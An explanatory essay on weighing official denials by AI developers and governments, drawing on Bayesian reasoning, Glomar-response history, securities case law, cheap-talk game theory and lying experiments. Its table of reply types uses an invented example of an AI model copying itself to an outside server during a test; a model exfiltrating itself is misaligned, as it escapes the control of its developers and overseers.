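# How much evidence official denials by AI developers and governments carry

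## What an official denial is and how to weigh one

An official denial is a statement by someone entitled to speak for a company or government that a reported claim is false. Denials respond to news stories, leaks, lawsuits and questions from legislators. In artificial intelligence, the disputes concern what models can do, how developers trained them, what went wrong in testing and how armies use them. Outsiders can rarely settle these disputes immediately, because the developer holds the logs and training records and the defence ministry holds the contracts. Readers must therefore decide how much a denial should count against the allegation.

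A denial is official only if it comes from someone entitled to speak for the institution. A similar issue arises under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, because an agency that has officially acknowledged a fact can lose the right to keep silent about it. According to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, leaks do not count as official, nor do remarks to reporters by officials without authority to speak for the agency, and one agency's admission generally does not bind another. The same rule applies to denials. When an unnamed official tells a newspaper that a story is nonsense, no institution has denied it, and none will have to answer for the denial if the story turns out to be right.

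### Replies that resemble a denial

Suppose a newspaper reports that a developer's AI model copied itself to an outside server during a test in March. The company could reply in several different ways that reporters might all summarize as "the company pushed back". The wordings below are invented.

| Kind of reply | Example | How much of the report could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Official denial | "None of our models has ever copied itself to an outside server." | None of its main claim |
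| Narrow denial | "No model copied itself to an outside server on 14 March." | Everything except the date |
| Non-denial | "This is a reckless story built on anonymous gossip." | All of it |
| No comment | "We have no comment." | All of it |
| Neither confirm nor deny | "We never confirm or deny reports about security, accurate or not." | All of it |

A narrow denial rejects one detail or wording of a report and leaves its main claim unanswered. Lawyers call this a "negative pregnant". For example, a debtor who denies owing five hundred dollars may well owe four hundred. In US federal civil cases, under the rule reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 8*, a denial must respond to the substance of the allegation, and a party that disputes only part of it must admit the rest, but no such rule applies to press offices.

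A possible example comes from September 2026, when Puri's *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* reported on a Pentagon document, released under FOIA, that described OpenAI models with minimal refusal rates. OpenAI and officials disputed whether the wording appeared in the final contract. They may be right, but the Pentagon may still have asked for such models.

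A non-denial sounds like a rebuttal but denies nothing that anyone could check. The *Washington Post* editor Ben Bradlee usually gets credit for the phrase "non-denial denial", which he applied to evasive answers from the Nixon White House. A quick test is to write down what evidence would prove the statement false. A statement that only calls a report "reckless" or "gossip" fails this test because no evidence could disprove it.

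"No comment" and "neither confirm nor deny" are often interchangeable in ordinary journalism. In the strict sense, though, "neither confirm nor deny" is a standing policy of giving the same non-answer whether or not the claim is true. "No comment" can be chosen case by case, so a spokesperson can use it one day and issue a flat denial the next.

### The Glomar case

Officials call that policy the "Glomar response", after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship built for the CIA to salvage a Soviet submarine that sank in the Pacific in March 1968 with nuclear missiles aboard. The billionaire Howard Hughes supplied the cover story, that the ship would mine minerals from the ocean floor. The cover held through the salvage attempt of 1974 but failed after burglars took papers from Hughes's office. The CIA's director, William Colby, persuaded many news organisations to hold the story, until the columnist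 Jack Anderson broke it in March 1975.

Harriet Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for *Rolling Stone*, then filed a FOIA request for the CIA's records of its attempts to talk the press out of publishing, rather than for records about the submarine itself. The agency answered that whether such records existed was secret, and when she appealed, it said that government involvement "can neither be confirmed nor denied". The wording appears in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

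The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" and the practice are both older than the Glomar Explorer. The word history *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025) traces the phrase to a Philadelphia newspaper editor in 1828. *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* (Langbart, 2024) describes a June 1878 order in which Secretary of State William Evarts told his staff to give outsiders neither a yes nor a no about anything the department had done or proposed to do.

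In 1976 the appeals court reversed a judgment in the CIA's favour because the lower court had examined secret affidavits without first making the agency explain itself in public as fully as it could. Phillippi had not disputed that the government may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, and the court did not decide that question. The Carter administration then abandoned that position. According to the D.C. Circuit's second *Phillippi* ruling (1981), the government acknowledged in May 1977 that the CIA had run the project and had tried to keep the press quiet. It also admitted having 154 documents of the kind Phillippi wanted. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld 4.

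### What a denial does to the odds

How much weight a denial deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the accused would issue this denial if the allegation were true, divided by the probability that they would issue it if the allegation were false. If the ratio is 1, the guilty and the innocent are equally likely to issue the denial, so it is not evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more the denial counts in the speaker's favour.

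Some assumed numbers make this concrete. Before hearing any reply, a reader gives the allegation a 30% chance of being true. Statisticians call that figure the prior. The accused would deny 90% of the time if the allegation were true and 98% of the time if it were false. Now picture 1,000 allegations of this sort:

- 300 are true, and the accused deny 270 of them.
- 700 are false, and the accused deny 686 of them.

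Of the 1,000 allegations, 956 are denied, and 270 of those, or 28%, are true. This 28% is the posterior, the probability that an allegation is true given the evidence, which here is the denial. The denial lowers the probability by two percentage points, from 30%. Of the 44 allegations that are not denied, 30 are true, so the probability rises to 68% when there is no denial.

The same calculation works for any prior if the reader uses odds. To get the odds after the evidence, the reader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds are 3 to 7. A denial multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which barely changes them. A missing denial multiplies them by 0.10/0.02, or 5.

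If a guilty party would instead deny only 30% of the time, perhaps because it fears exposure or a penalty, guilty parties produce 90 denials against the same 686 from innocent ones. A denial then lowers the probability of guilt to 12%. With the same wording and tone, the denial carries more weight because a guilty party would be less likely to issue it.

So a reader learns little from a routine denial but can learn a lot when an expected denial doesn't come. The 68% is fragile, though, because it assumes that innocent parties stay silent only 2% of the time. If they leave one story in ten unanswered, as a firm with many press inquiries easily might, then silence is as common among the innocent as among the guilty, and the probability stays at 30%. Readers therefore need to know how often a speaker normally responds before they infer anything from its silence.

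In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a manufacturer, Basic Incorporated, that publicly denied merger talks three times before it agreed to a merger. Some lawyers had argued that a company's "no comment" amounts to an admission that talks are under way. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that this may well be true, to the extent that companies truthfully deny rumours when nothing is happening and say "no comment" when something is. *Silence, and Truth, Is Golden*, in the Los Angeles Times, concluded that people would probably take even a "no comment" as confirmation.

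A "neither confirm nor deny" policy is meant to prevent this inference by keeping the likelihood ratio at 1. It works only if the agency gives the same reply whether or not it holds any records. US Navy regulations, quoted in *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response*, warn that an office that replied "no record" when it had none, and refused to answer when it had some, would disclose the secret through the pattern of its replies. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, gives public bodies the same advice in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*. It cites a tribunal's observation that a denial today lets a later requester who receives no denial infer that the information is held. An agency that sticks to the policy also cannot clear itself of a false allegation.

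### Five questions to put to a denial

1. What exactly does the speaker deny? Set the allegation and the reply side by side and look for the gap. Basic told the market that its management knew of no corporate development to explain heavy trading in its shares. The trial court took this as a statement about leaks, which could be true in the middle of merger talks. The Supreme Court thought the more natural reading covered the talks themselves. Another appeals court had earlier accepted a very similar sentence from a company called Heublein as literally true.

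2. For what period? The trial court in the Basic case found that no negotiations were going on at the time of the first denial, in October 1977, and that negotiations were going on by the second and third. A denial in the present tense covers the day of issue. "We are not training such a model" is compatible with having finished last week.

3. Would the speaker know? A litigant who lacks the knowledge to answer an allegation must say so under the federal pleading rule, but a spokesperson has no such duty. Public listings gave the *Glomar Explorer* as a research ship belonging to the Summa Corporation, and an honest official working from those listings would have denied government ownership in good faith. Someone outside the secret denies at the same rate either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however sincere the person is.

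4. Who could check? Verification means a check by someone who does not depend on the word of the party denying. In the Glomar affair it came partly from an unrelated tax case in Los Angeles, where the government released papers about a "recovery program" under commercial cover. After that it could no longer refuse to confirm any involvement with the ship. Secret evidence shown only to a judge is a weaker check, as the D.C. Circuit noted in 1976, because nobody with an interest in disclosure gets to criticise it.

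5. What would a lie cost? US securities law forbids companies to make false statements about material facts (those a reasonable investor would care about) but generally lets them keep quiet. A listed company with a merger to hide therefore has a lawful alternative to lying, and shareholders who sold on the strength of a false denial can sue, as Basic's did. Where a lie costs nothing, the 90% in the example above is the sensible guess for how often a guilty party would deny. Where it could end in court, something nearer 30% may be.

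The answers to the first two questions determine which claim the probabilities apply to, often a narrower one than the headline claim. The other three help to estimate how differently the guilty and the innocent would reply.

### Four outcomes

After more evidence comes in, a denial can be classified in one of four ways. It is borne out if independent evidence supports it, and contradicted if independent evidence shows that the denied claim was substantially true. It is true but misleading if it is literally accurate but would have led an ordinary reader to believe something false. Otherwise it is unresolved. A contradicted denial is not necessarily a lie, because the speaker may have been mistaken.

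Whether a denial counts as true but misleading or as contradicted can depend on how one reads a sentence. The trial court's findings bore out Basic's first denial. Basic's claim to know of no developments was at best true but misleading if read narrowly, and it was contradicted on the reading the Supreme Court preferred.

Many denials have to be judged "unresolved", partly because the party that denies usually holds the evidence and the law often lets it withhold that evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, counted more than 5,000 neither-confirm-nor-deny replies from US agencies over the fiscal years 2017 to 2021. More than 2,700 came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the CIA and FBI supplied no figures. Press coverage seldom forces an agency to answer. *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither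 Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), by EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the NSA, compares two cases. The CIA had to respond to a request about drone strikes because it had already acknowledged having records, but the NSA did not have to respond to EPIC's own request, despite widespread news reports, because it had acknowledged nothing.

Judgments can also change over time. In 1981, six years after newspapers described the submarine mission, the D.C. Circuit still declined to treat the story as established. The judges suggested that the submarine story might be a second cover story, and that the CIA had reason to handle true and false accounts of its missions alike so that adversaries could not tell them apart. They wrote that the truth "remains either unrevealed or unconfirmed". Langbart, an archivist at the US National Archives, now recounts the attempt to raise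 the submarine as fact.

There is also a statistical reason to keep the category. Suppose someone collects 100 denials and finds 10 contradicted, 5 borne out and 85 unresolved. Two-thirds of the settled denials were false, but the settled cases are not a fair sample. A false denial can leave a document for someone to leak, while a true one may leave nothing to find, so the false share may be higher among settled cases than among all denials. Well-kept secrets have the opposite effect, because they leave false denials unresolved. The 100 cases establish only that between 10 and 95 of the denials were false.

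## What game theory says about denials

The weight of a denial depends mainly on how often a guilty party would issue the same one, which readers usually have to guess. Game theory offers a way to derive that frequency from what the accused stands to gain and lose. Game theorists model the speaker and the audience as players and look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does as well as it can given what the other does.

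How much evidence a denial carries depends heavily on what limits the speaker's choice of message. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) distinguish three cases. In cheap talk, the speaker's payoff depends on the truth and on what the audience does, but never on the message. In signalling, which economists associate with Michael Spence, sending the message lowers the speaker's payoff. With verifiable information, the truth restricts which messages the speaker can send, so some lies are impossible. A press statement about a secret is usually cheap talk. Sworn testimony is closer to signalling, and a published log that nobody could have forged is verifiable information.

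### Why free denials carry no information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only when she could do it well, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she claims high ability regardless and Rayco learns nothing by asking.

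An accused company is in Sally's second position. Take the 1,000 allegations from the earlier example, 300 of them true, and suppose readers believed every denial. All 300 guilty parties would deny, because a denial would clear them without penalty. Readers who understand this know that 300 of the 1,000 denials are false, so they still put the chance of guilt at 30% after hearing one. Economists call this pooling, because guilty and innocent speakers send the same message. Separating would require the guilty to say something different, and they have no reason to. This also hurts the innocent, who can't set themselves apart by denying more indignantly, because liars can sound just as indignant.

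Conflicts of interest are often milder than that. In the model that founded this field, by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the speaker knows a quantity and wants the audience to believe a somewhat different one. In equilibrium the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and the intervals can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

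Suppose the severity of an incident is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The company would like readers to believe a figure 10 points below the truth. It doesn't want them to believe 0 when the truth is 60, perhaps because customers would then skip a fix they need. The company can't credibly announce an exact figure. If readers took figures at face value, a company whose incident had a severity of 70 would announce 60. Readers would learn to add 10, and the company would learn to subtract another 10.

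Two rough words can still be credible, though. Let "minor" stand for 0 to 70 and "serious" for 70 to 100. Readers who hear "minor" estimate 35, and readers who hear "serious" estimate 85. A company whose true figure is 60 would like readers to think 50, which is nearer to 35, so it chooses "minor". A company whose true figure is 80 would like them to think 70, which is nearer to 85, so it chooses "serious". Both companies want readers to believe a figure below the truth, but the wrong word would move readers' estimate further from the one they want. If a company wanted readers to believe a figure 25 or more points below the truth, even these two words would no longer be credible.

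Statements that are free to make deserve more weight when the audience will act on them in ways that can hurt the speaker. A software firm that tells its customers whether they need an urgent patch is in that position. A firm that answers a yes-or-no accusation generally isn't, because it wants people to believe "no" whether or not it's true.

Farrell and Rabin caution against pushing this reasoning too far. An equilibrium in which everyone ignores all talk always exists, but they call it absurd when Sally has no reason to lie, because people who share a language don't behave that way. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also say that real people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than the theory implies, which experiments can test.

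### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Companies and governments rarely speak to a single audience, and a second audience can make a statement more or less credible when lying carries no direct penalty. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations is true and two audiences who must each choose an action without knowing. The speaker can talk honestly to one audience in private only if, in both situations, telling the truth leaves the speaker at least as well off as lying. In public, this condition only has to hold for the speaker's combined gains and losses from both audiences.

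Suppose someone alleges that a developer secretly has a model much stronger than any it sells. The allegation would please investors and alarm regulators. The entries below are invented, and each shows what the developer gains by telling the truth rather than lying.

| | Investors only | Regulators only | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| The model does not exist | −3 | +4 | +1 |

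In private, the developer would always tell investors that it had the model and always tell regulators that it did not. In public, the developer would lose slightly more with one audience than it gained with the other by lying, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants its bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor.

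The effect is fragile. If regulators' alarm lowered the developer's payoff by 8 instead of 4 when the model existed, the public total in that row would be −3, and the developer would deny having the model in either case. Mutual discipline also requires that the developer want the two audiences to believe different things. When the allegation concerns a safety failure, the developer wants both investors and regulators to disbelieve it, so addressing them together gives it no added reason to be honest.

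A second audience can also prevent honest communication that would have happened in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They mention summit talks between heads of state, where public statements might leave "only vacuous posturing". Similarly, a defence ministry with good reason to tell its own legislators the truth about a weapon but mislead a rival may brief a closed committee honestly and then issue an uninformative public denial. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer when someone says privately what they could have said in public. Reporters face this question whenever a company denies a story off the record.

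### A game in which a false denial can backfire

Suppose now that a lie carries some risk. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The allegation is true with probability *q*. The accused knows whether it is true, and the reader doesn't.
2. The accused denies or admits. Innocent parties always deny.
3. The reader hears the reply. After a denial, the reader puts the probability that the allegation is true at *m*.
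4. If the denial is false, someone exposes it with probability *p*, and the liar then pays a penalty *F*.

A denial is worth *B* to the accused if the reader fully believes it, and proportionately less if the reader only partly believes it, so its value is *B*(1 − *m*). An admission is worth nothing. A guilty party that denies loses *pF* on average, so it weighs *B*(1 − *m*) against *pF*.

If *q* = 0.3, *B* = 100 and every guilty party denies, a denial leaves the reader's estimate of guilt at 30% and earns the denier 100 × 0.7 = 70. As long as the expected penalty *pF* is below 70, every guilty party gains by lying, so a denial is uninformative. Raising the expected penalty from 10 to 60 costs liars money without making denials more informative.

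Above 70, the guilty can't all lie, because lying would then lose money. They can't all confess either, unless the expected penalty reaches 100. If they did, the reader would trust every denial completely, a denial would be worth 100, and lying would pay again. The share of liars therefore settles where lying and confessing pay the same:

*B*(1 − *m*) = *pF*, so *m* = 1 − *pF*/*B*.

The share *d* of guilty parties that deny has to produce this belief. Since *m* = *qd*/(*qd* + 1 − *q*), a little algebra gives

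*d* = [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × [(*B* − *pF*)/*pF*].

When the expected penalty is 80, *m* is 20% and *d* is (0.7/0.3) × (20/80), or about 58%. Out of 1,000 allegations, 175 of the 300 guilty parties and all 700 innocent ones deny, so 175 of the 875 denials, or 20%, are false. Because the innocent always deny, *d* is also the likelihood ratio of a denial.

| Expected penalty (*pF*) | Guilty parties that deny | False denials per 1,000 allegations | Reader's belief in the allegation after a denial |
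|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 300 | 30% |
| 70 | 100% | 300 | 30% |
| 75 | 78% | 233 | 25% |
| 80 | 58% | 175 | 20% |
| 90 | 26% | 78 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Guilty parties differ a little in their stakes and their willingness to take risks, and at an expected penalty of 80, about 58% of them, the boldest, risk a denial. The result therefore doesn't require anyone to choose at random.

The penalty usually has to be much larger than the expected penalty. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, denials carry no information until *F* passes 700, seven times the value of a fully believed denial, and they become fully reliable only when it reaches 1,000. If the chance is one in two, the thresholds are 140 and 200. For a guilty party to deny only 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, the expected penalty here would have to be about 89.

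### Which assumptions matter

The figures 70 and 100 depend on assumptions that often fail. The table changes one at a time and leaves *B* at 100.

| Change to the game | Expected penalty above which denials carry information | Expected penalty at which they are fully reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 100 |
| The allegation looks unlikely beforehand (*q* = 0.05) | 95 | 100 |
| The allegation looks likely beforehand (*q* = 0.6) | 40 | 100 |
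| An admission costs the speaker 50 | 120 | 150 |
| Exposure, at even odds, also wipes out what the denial earned | 35 | 50 |
| One innocent party in ten stays silent, and the guilty may too | 0 | 81 |

A denial of an unlikely allegation adds little to readers' initial doubt. Readers who already doubt the allegation will mostly accept a denial, so a developer or government gains a lot by lying, and only a heavy penalty deters the lie.

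Admissions usually lead to costs such as fines, lawsuits or lost contracts, which raise the thresholds. If a confession would ruin the company anyway, a penalty for lying may have little effect.

The result changes most when some innocent parties stay silent. In the basic game, no innocent party is ever silent, so silence reveals guilt. If one innocent party in ten leaves stories unanswered, a guilty party can stay silent without proving its guilt. Only about 49% of guilty parties then deny at an expected penalty of 50, which has no effect in the basic game. The reader's belief that the party is guilty falls to 19% after a denial and rises to 69% after silence. A listed company with a merger to hide, such as Basic, can choose silence. Denials can therefore be informative at modest penalties, provided that silence would also have been an acceptable response.

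The penalty must also rarely fall on innocent parties. Suppose investigators wrongly judge 2% of true denials to be false. With a penalty of 1,000, an innocent party's expected loss is 20, which is small enough that it still denies. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected loss is 100, the most a denial can gain, so innocent parties stop denying as well. Penalties also can't exceed what the speaker has to lose, which may be very little for a company near bankruptcy or an official about to leave office.

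Penalties for false denials also leave room for true statements that mislead. Sobel argues in *Lying and Deception in Games* that deception does not require lying. If only false statements draw a penalty, a guilty company can reduce its expected penalty to zero by finding a true but misleading one. An innocent company could have denied the whole allegation without risk, so a narrow denial deserves roughly as much suspicion as silence. A reader who doesn't notice that the denial is narrow will give it the weight of a full one, even though the company risked no penalty by making it.

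### When bigger lies cost more

The denial game has one allegation and two possible answers. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, instead uses Crawford and Sobel's scale and assumes that a bigger lie reduces the speaker's payoff more. This loss may come from the chance of a later audit and a penalty, the work of faking the figures, or discomfort with lying. A multiplier, *k*, sets the overall size of these losses.

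In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost everyone exaggerates, and the audience knows it and discounts accordingly. Because listeners expect exaggeration, they would discount an honest statement too. Kartik compares this to stock analysts who give inflated recommendations because their firms do business with the companies they rate. As *k*, which scales the penalty for lying, becomes very large, speakers approach honesty. As it shrinks towards zero, more of them pool by making the same claim, and claims become extremely inflated.

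At any level of *k*, however, some pooling remains at the top of the scale, because speakers who have made the strongest possible claim can't exaggerate further. For an accused company, that claim is a flat denial. Kartik's result suggests that flat denials come both from companies with clean records and from companies with minor trouble, even where lying is costly. Modest admissions are more revealing, although the truth is likely to be somewhat worse than the admission.

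### Reputation

A speaker who will face more allegations later has another reason to avoid being caught lying. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as cheap talk that states repeat indefinitely. A state caught bluffing is less able to communicate and less likely to get what it wants in the near future, and fear of this keeps some of its statements honest. In the denial game, lost credibility is part of *F*.

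*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) describes a limit to reputation. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate information, and in some situations they then gain by using that credibility to deceive. Suppose a company caught in a false denial would lose 500 in future credibility, and the chance of exposure is 20%, so the expected penalty is 100. If being believed about an ordinary allegation is worth 100, the company's denials are fully reliable. But when an allegation threatens its survival and being believed is worth 1,000, the expected penalty is only a tenth of that value. Denials begin to be informative at seven-tenths, so a guilty company would certainly deny. A long record of accurate statements about small matters is therefore weak evidence that a denial about a very large one is true.

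A denial also affects the speaker's reputation only if somebody eventually checks it. If the truth never comes out, the speaker's record is the same whether the denial was true or false.

### When the innocent can prove it

Results are very different when speakers can prove what they claim. Kartik traces this line of work to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 each studied agents that can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose an outside auditor gives five AI developers safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which they can publish or withhold but not alter. If all five stay quiet, the public assumes each has the average score, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The public then knows that the remaining scores are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The last two scores average 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the lowest score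 remains unpublished, and the public can infer it from that developer's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

The argument implies that every innocent party facing an allegation will publish its proof, and that readers should assume anyone who merely denies the allegation is guilty. It fails when outsiders don't know whether proof exists. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 accused parties are innocent, but that only some of the 700 have proof and all who have it publish it.

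| Innocent parties that hold proof | Innocent parties left without proof | Chance that a party without published proof is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35 | 90% |
| 50% | 350 | 46% |
| 5% | 665 | 31% |

If a company's logs cover 95% of its activity, a denial without evidence looks very bad. If they cover 5%, the denial barely changes how likely the allegation seems. A company that expects to have something to hide therefore benefits if outsiders are unsure what it records. One that expects to be innocent benefits if everyone knows in advance that its logs are complete. Unravelling also weakens when showing proof would harm the company, for example by revealing trade secrets in the logs, because an innocent company may then prefer to live with some suspicion.

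Kartik's framework connects these results. Suppose speakers strongly want to mislead and can be vague without penalty. If lying also carries no penalty, listeners learn nothing. If the penalty for lying is prohibitive, the result is unravelling, in which speakers end up disclosing what they know. Real denials fall between these extremes.

### Refusing to answer on purpose

Agencies that neither confirm nor deny are pooling deliberately to try to prevent unravelling. A game from Farrell and Rabin fits this policy well. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one of the tasks or as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself. Rayco earns 5 if it assigns her the right task, loses 2 if it assigns the wrong one, and earns 3 if it hires her as a manager. If Rayco has to guess, it averages only 1.5 from assigning a task, so it makes her a manager, which is what she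 wants. She therefore keeps quiet, and she can truthfully point out that she would do so whichever task was right, so Rayco learns nothing from her silence.

In the denial game, refusing every request earns an agency less when it has no secret records, but the same on average as denying truthfully. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 requests and holds secret records in 300 cases. If it truthfully denies having records in the other 700 and refuses to answer in these 300, readers can tell that every refusal means it holds records. The agency earns 100 in each of the 700 cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 70. If it refuses every time, readers still put the chance of secret records at 30%, and it earns 70 every time.

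Blanket refusal is therefore better than straight answers only when confirming a secret does damage beyond the loss of belief. If each confirmation lowered the agency's payoff by a further 200, straight answers would average 10 instead of 70. Confirming an intelligence operation may well do that sort of damage. Confirming a company's product plan usually does less, which may be why few companies adopt a strict version of the policy.

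The agency also has to resist the temptation to deny false rumours about itself. Each truthful denial would earn it 100 immediately instead of 70, but would weaken the later refusals that the US Navy and Britain's information regulator want to protect.

Farrell and Gibbons describe a different benefit of saying nothing when there are two audiences. A boss has one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay with the firm only if she thinks her chances are reasonable. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other leaves. If the boss remains "inscrutable", both may stay. A government could benefit in the same way from doubt about whether it has a secret weapon. If both audiences thought there was a 30% chance that it did, that might be enough to make a rival cautious but not enough to alarm voters at home. Confirming the weapon would alarm the voters, and a believed denial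 would remove the rival's reason for caution.

### Paying to be believed

An innocent party that can't prove its case may still be able to do something that a guilty party would lose too much by doing. In Spence's 1973 model, education is harder for less able workers, so employers can infer ability from a degree even if the degree teaches nothing useful. An accused company could let outside investigators read its records. On the same scale, where full belief is worth 100, this separates the innocent from the guilty if an innocent company would lose less than 100 by doing it and a guilty one, which expects the investigators to find something, would lose more than 100. If the guilty would lose only 60, they would open their records too.

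A costly denial is evidence of innocence only if it would cost a guilty party more than an innocent one. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that a speaker who openly wastes money can sometimes convey more than talk alone would, and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) extends their analysis. Waste helps in their setting because speakers with different information want different things from the audience. In the denial game, guilty and innocent parties value being believed equally and would waste the same amount to achieve it, so a lavish publicity campaign that costs both the same is no evidence of innocence.

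Political scientists face a related problem with threats, since a government that would not fight can make the same threats as one that would. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat more credible. A government can sink costs, by spending something it can't get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer a loss only if it backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what happens later. Varying the two separately gives four kinds of cost. The counterparts for denials in the last column are illustrations and do not come from Quek.

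| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct or events? | Example for a threat | Counterpart for a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base in an ally's territory | Money spent at once on an outside inquiry |
| Installment | Later | No | Running that base for years | Paying resident inspectors every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | A public vow that would embarrass a leader who broke it | A sworn statement |
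| Reducible | Now | Yes | Shelters that make a later war less costly | A bond that the company gets back if an inquiry clears it |

Quek's survey experiments tested all four kinds of cost on threats. When the costs were small, only reducible costs made a threat more credible. Most real actions combine several kinds. One of Quek's examples is President Kennedy's 1962 blockade of Cuba, which carried the costs of announcing it and the future costs and risks of maintaining it.

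For denials, it matters most whether the cost depends on the truth. Sunk and installment costs fall equally on the innocent and the guilty, unless the money makes lies more likely to be detected, which raises *p*. Sworn statements and bonds impose the cost on liars, as *F* does in the denial game. A bond has the advantage that someone else already holds the money when the lie is exposed. A sworn statement works less well if exposure takes ten years, because the people who signed it may have left. Fearon made a similar point about governments, whose leaders change before distant commitments fall due.

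Threats are easier to make credible than reassurances, Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a theoretical paper on relations between states. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to do so, since only a bluffer will ever have to break the vow. Reassuring signals usually put even an honest sender at some disadvantage. A peaceful state that cuts its forces is more exposed to third parties, and one that buys only defensive weapons may give up more efficient ones. Honest states therefore send weaker signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up too much. Yoder bases this argument on the signals other scholars have proposed and acknowledges that how often states use each kind is an empirical question.

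An official denial about a dangerous system is an attempt to reassure. A sworn denial resembles the leader's vow, because an honest speaker gives up very little by making it. Opening records, by contrast, can expose trade secrets or military weaknesses even when there is nothing incriminating to find.

This cost can keep an innocent company from clearing itself. If no other accused company opens its records and readers initially think the allegation 30% likely, a plain denial earns an innocent company 70, so full clearance adds only 30. If access would cost it 40, it will keep its records closed. If readers initially think the allegation 5% likely, clearance adds only 5, so even a low-cost inspection may not be worthwhile. A refusal to open the records is then poor evidence of guilt.

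Yoder gives another reason to doubt reassurances from states that are gaining power. A hostile state that is still weak has a strong incentive to cooperate until it is stronger, so its cooperation now may not last. Likewise, a denial that a military programme exists can be true today but give outsiders little evidence of whether one will exist next year.

Public opinion at home may not do much to deter false denials either. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances to a rival than for abandoning threats, or did not punish them at all. The experiments did not test false denials of secret weapons, but if voters are just as forgiving about those, public anger would add little to the penalty *F*, and governments would risk less by lying about their weapons than about most other things.

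## Experiments on lying and on how people take denials

In the basic denial game, a guilty party lies whenever lying benefits it, so denials that carry no penalty provide no information. Experimenters can test that assumption by offering volunteers money for lying. Most volunteers lie much less than the theory predicts, though it is far from clear that a press office would behave the same way.

### Lying when nobody can check

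In the most common experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for a higher one. No single report can expose a liar, but a fair die lands on each face about a sixth of the time, so too many high reports across a group show that some people lied. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies that used die rolls, coin flips or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns.

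Suppose the task pays up to $1. If everyone told the truth, the average payment would be 50 cents, and if everyone lied as profitably as possible, it would be $1. Participants averaged about 62 cents, so they gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and its size made almost no difference. People didn't claim more with practice either.

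Suppose 100 people each flip a coin and are paid only if they report heads. If the group matches the average result, about 62 report heads. Assuming nobody who saw heads reports tails, about 12 of the 50 who saw tails lied, or about 23%. Seeing tails is like being guilty, and reporting heads is like denying it. If accused companies lied at that rate, then out of the 1,000 allegations in the earlier example, 70 guilty parties and 700 innocent ones would deny. A denial would lower the probability of guilt from 30% to 9%, even with no penalty for lying.

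That 9% is too optimistic because the pooled studies stop at $50, while a company may have billions of dollars at stake. The participants also faced no accusation and had no reputation or job to protect. In most of the studies, only the experimenter lost money when someone lied, although participants behaved very similarly in almost a dozen studies where the money came from another participant. The rate also depends on the task. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combines 565 experiments of four kinds and describes earlier findings on when people are dishonest as partly unclear and even contradictory.

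The reasons people hold back from lying may be more informative about denials than how often they lie. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to separate the possible motives. In one, participants drew from an urn in which the better-paid draw came up either 10% or 60% of the time. The share who lied to claim the better payment was almost 30 percentage points higher in the 60% version. A dislike of lying itself can't explain the difference, because the lie is the same in both cases, but a false claim looks less suspicious when the result is common.

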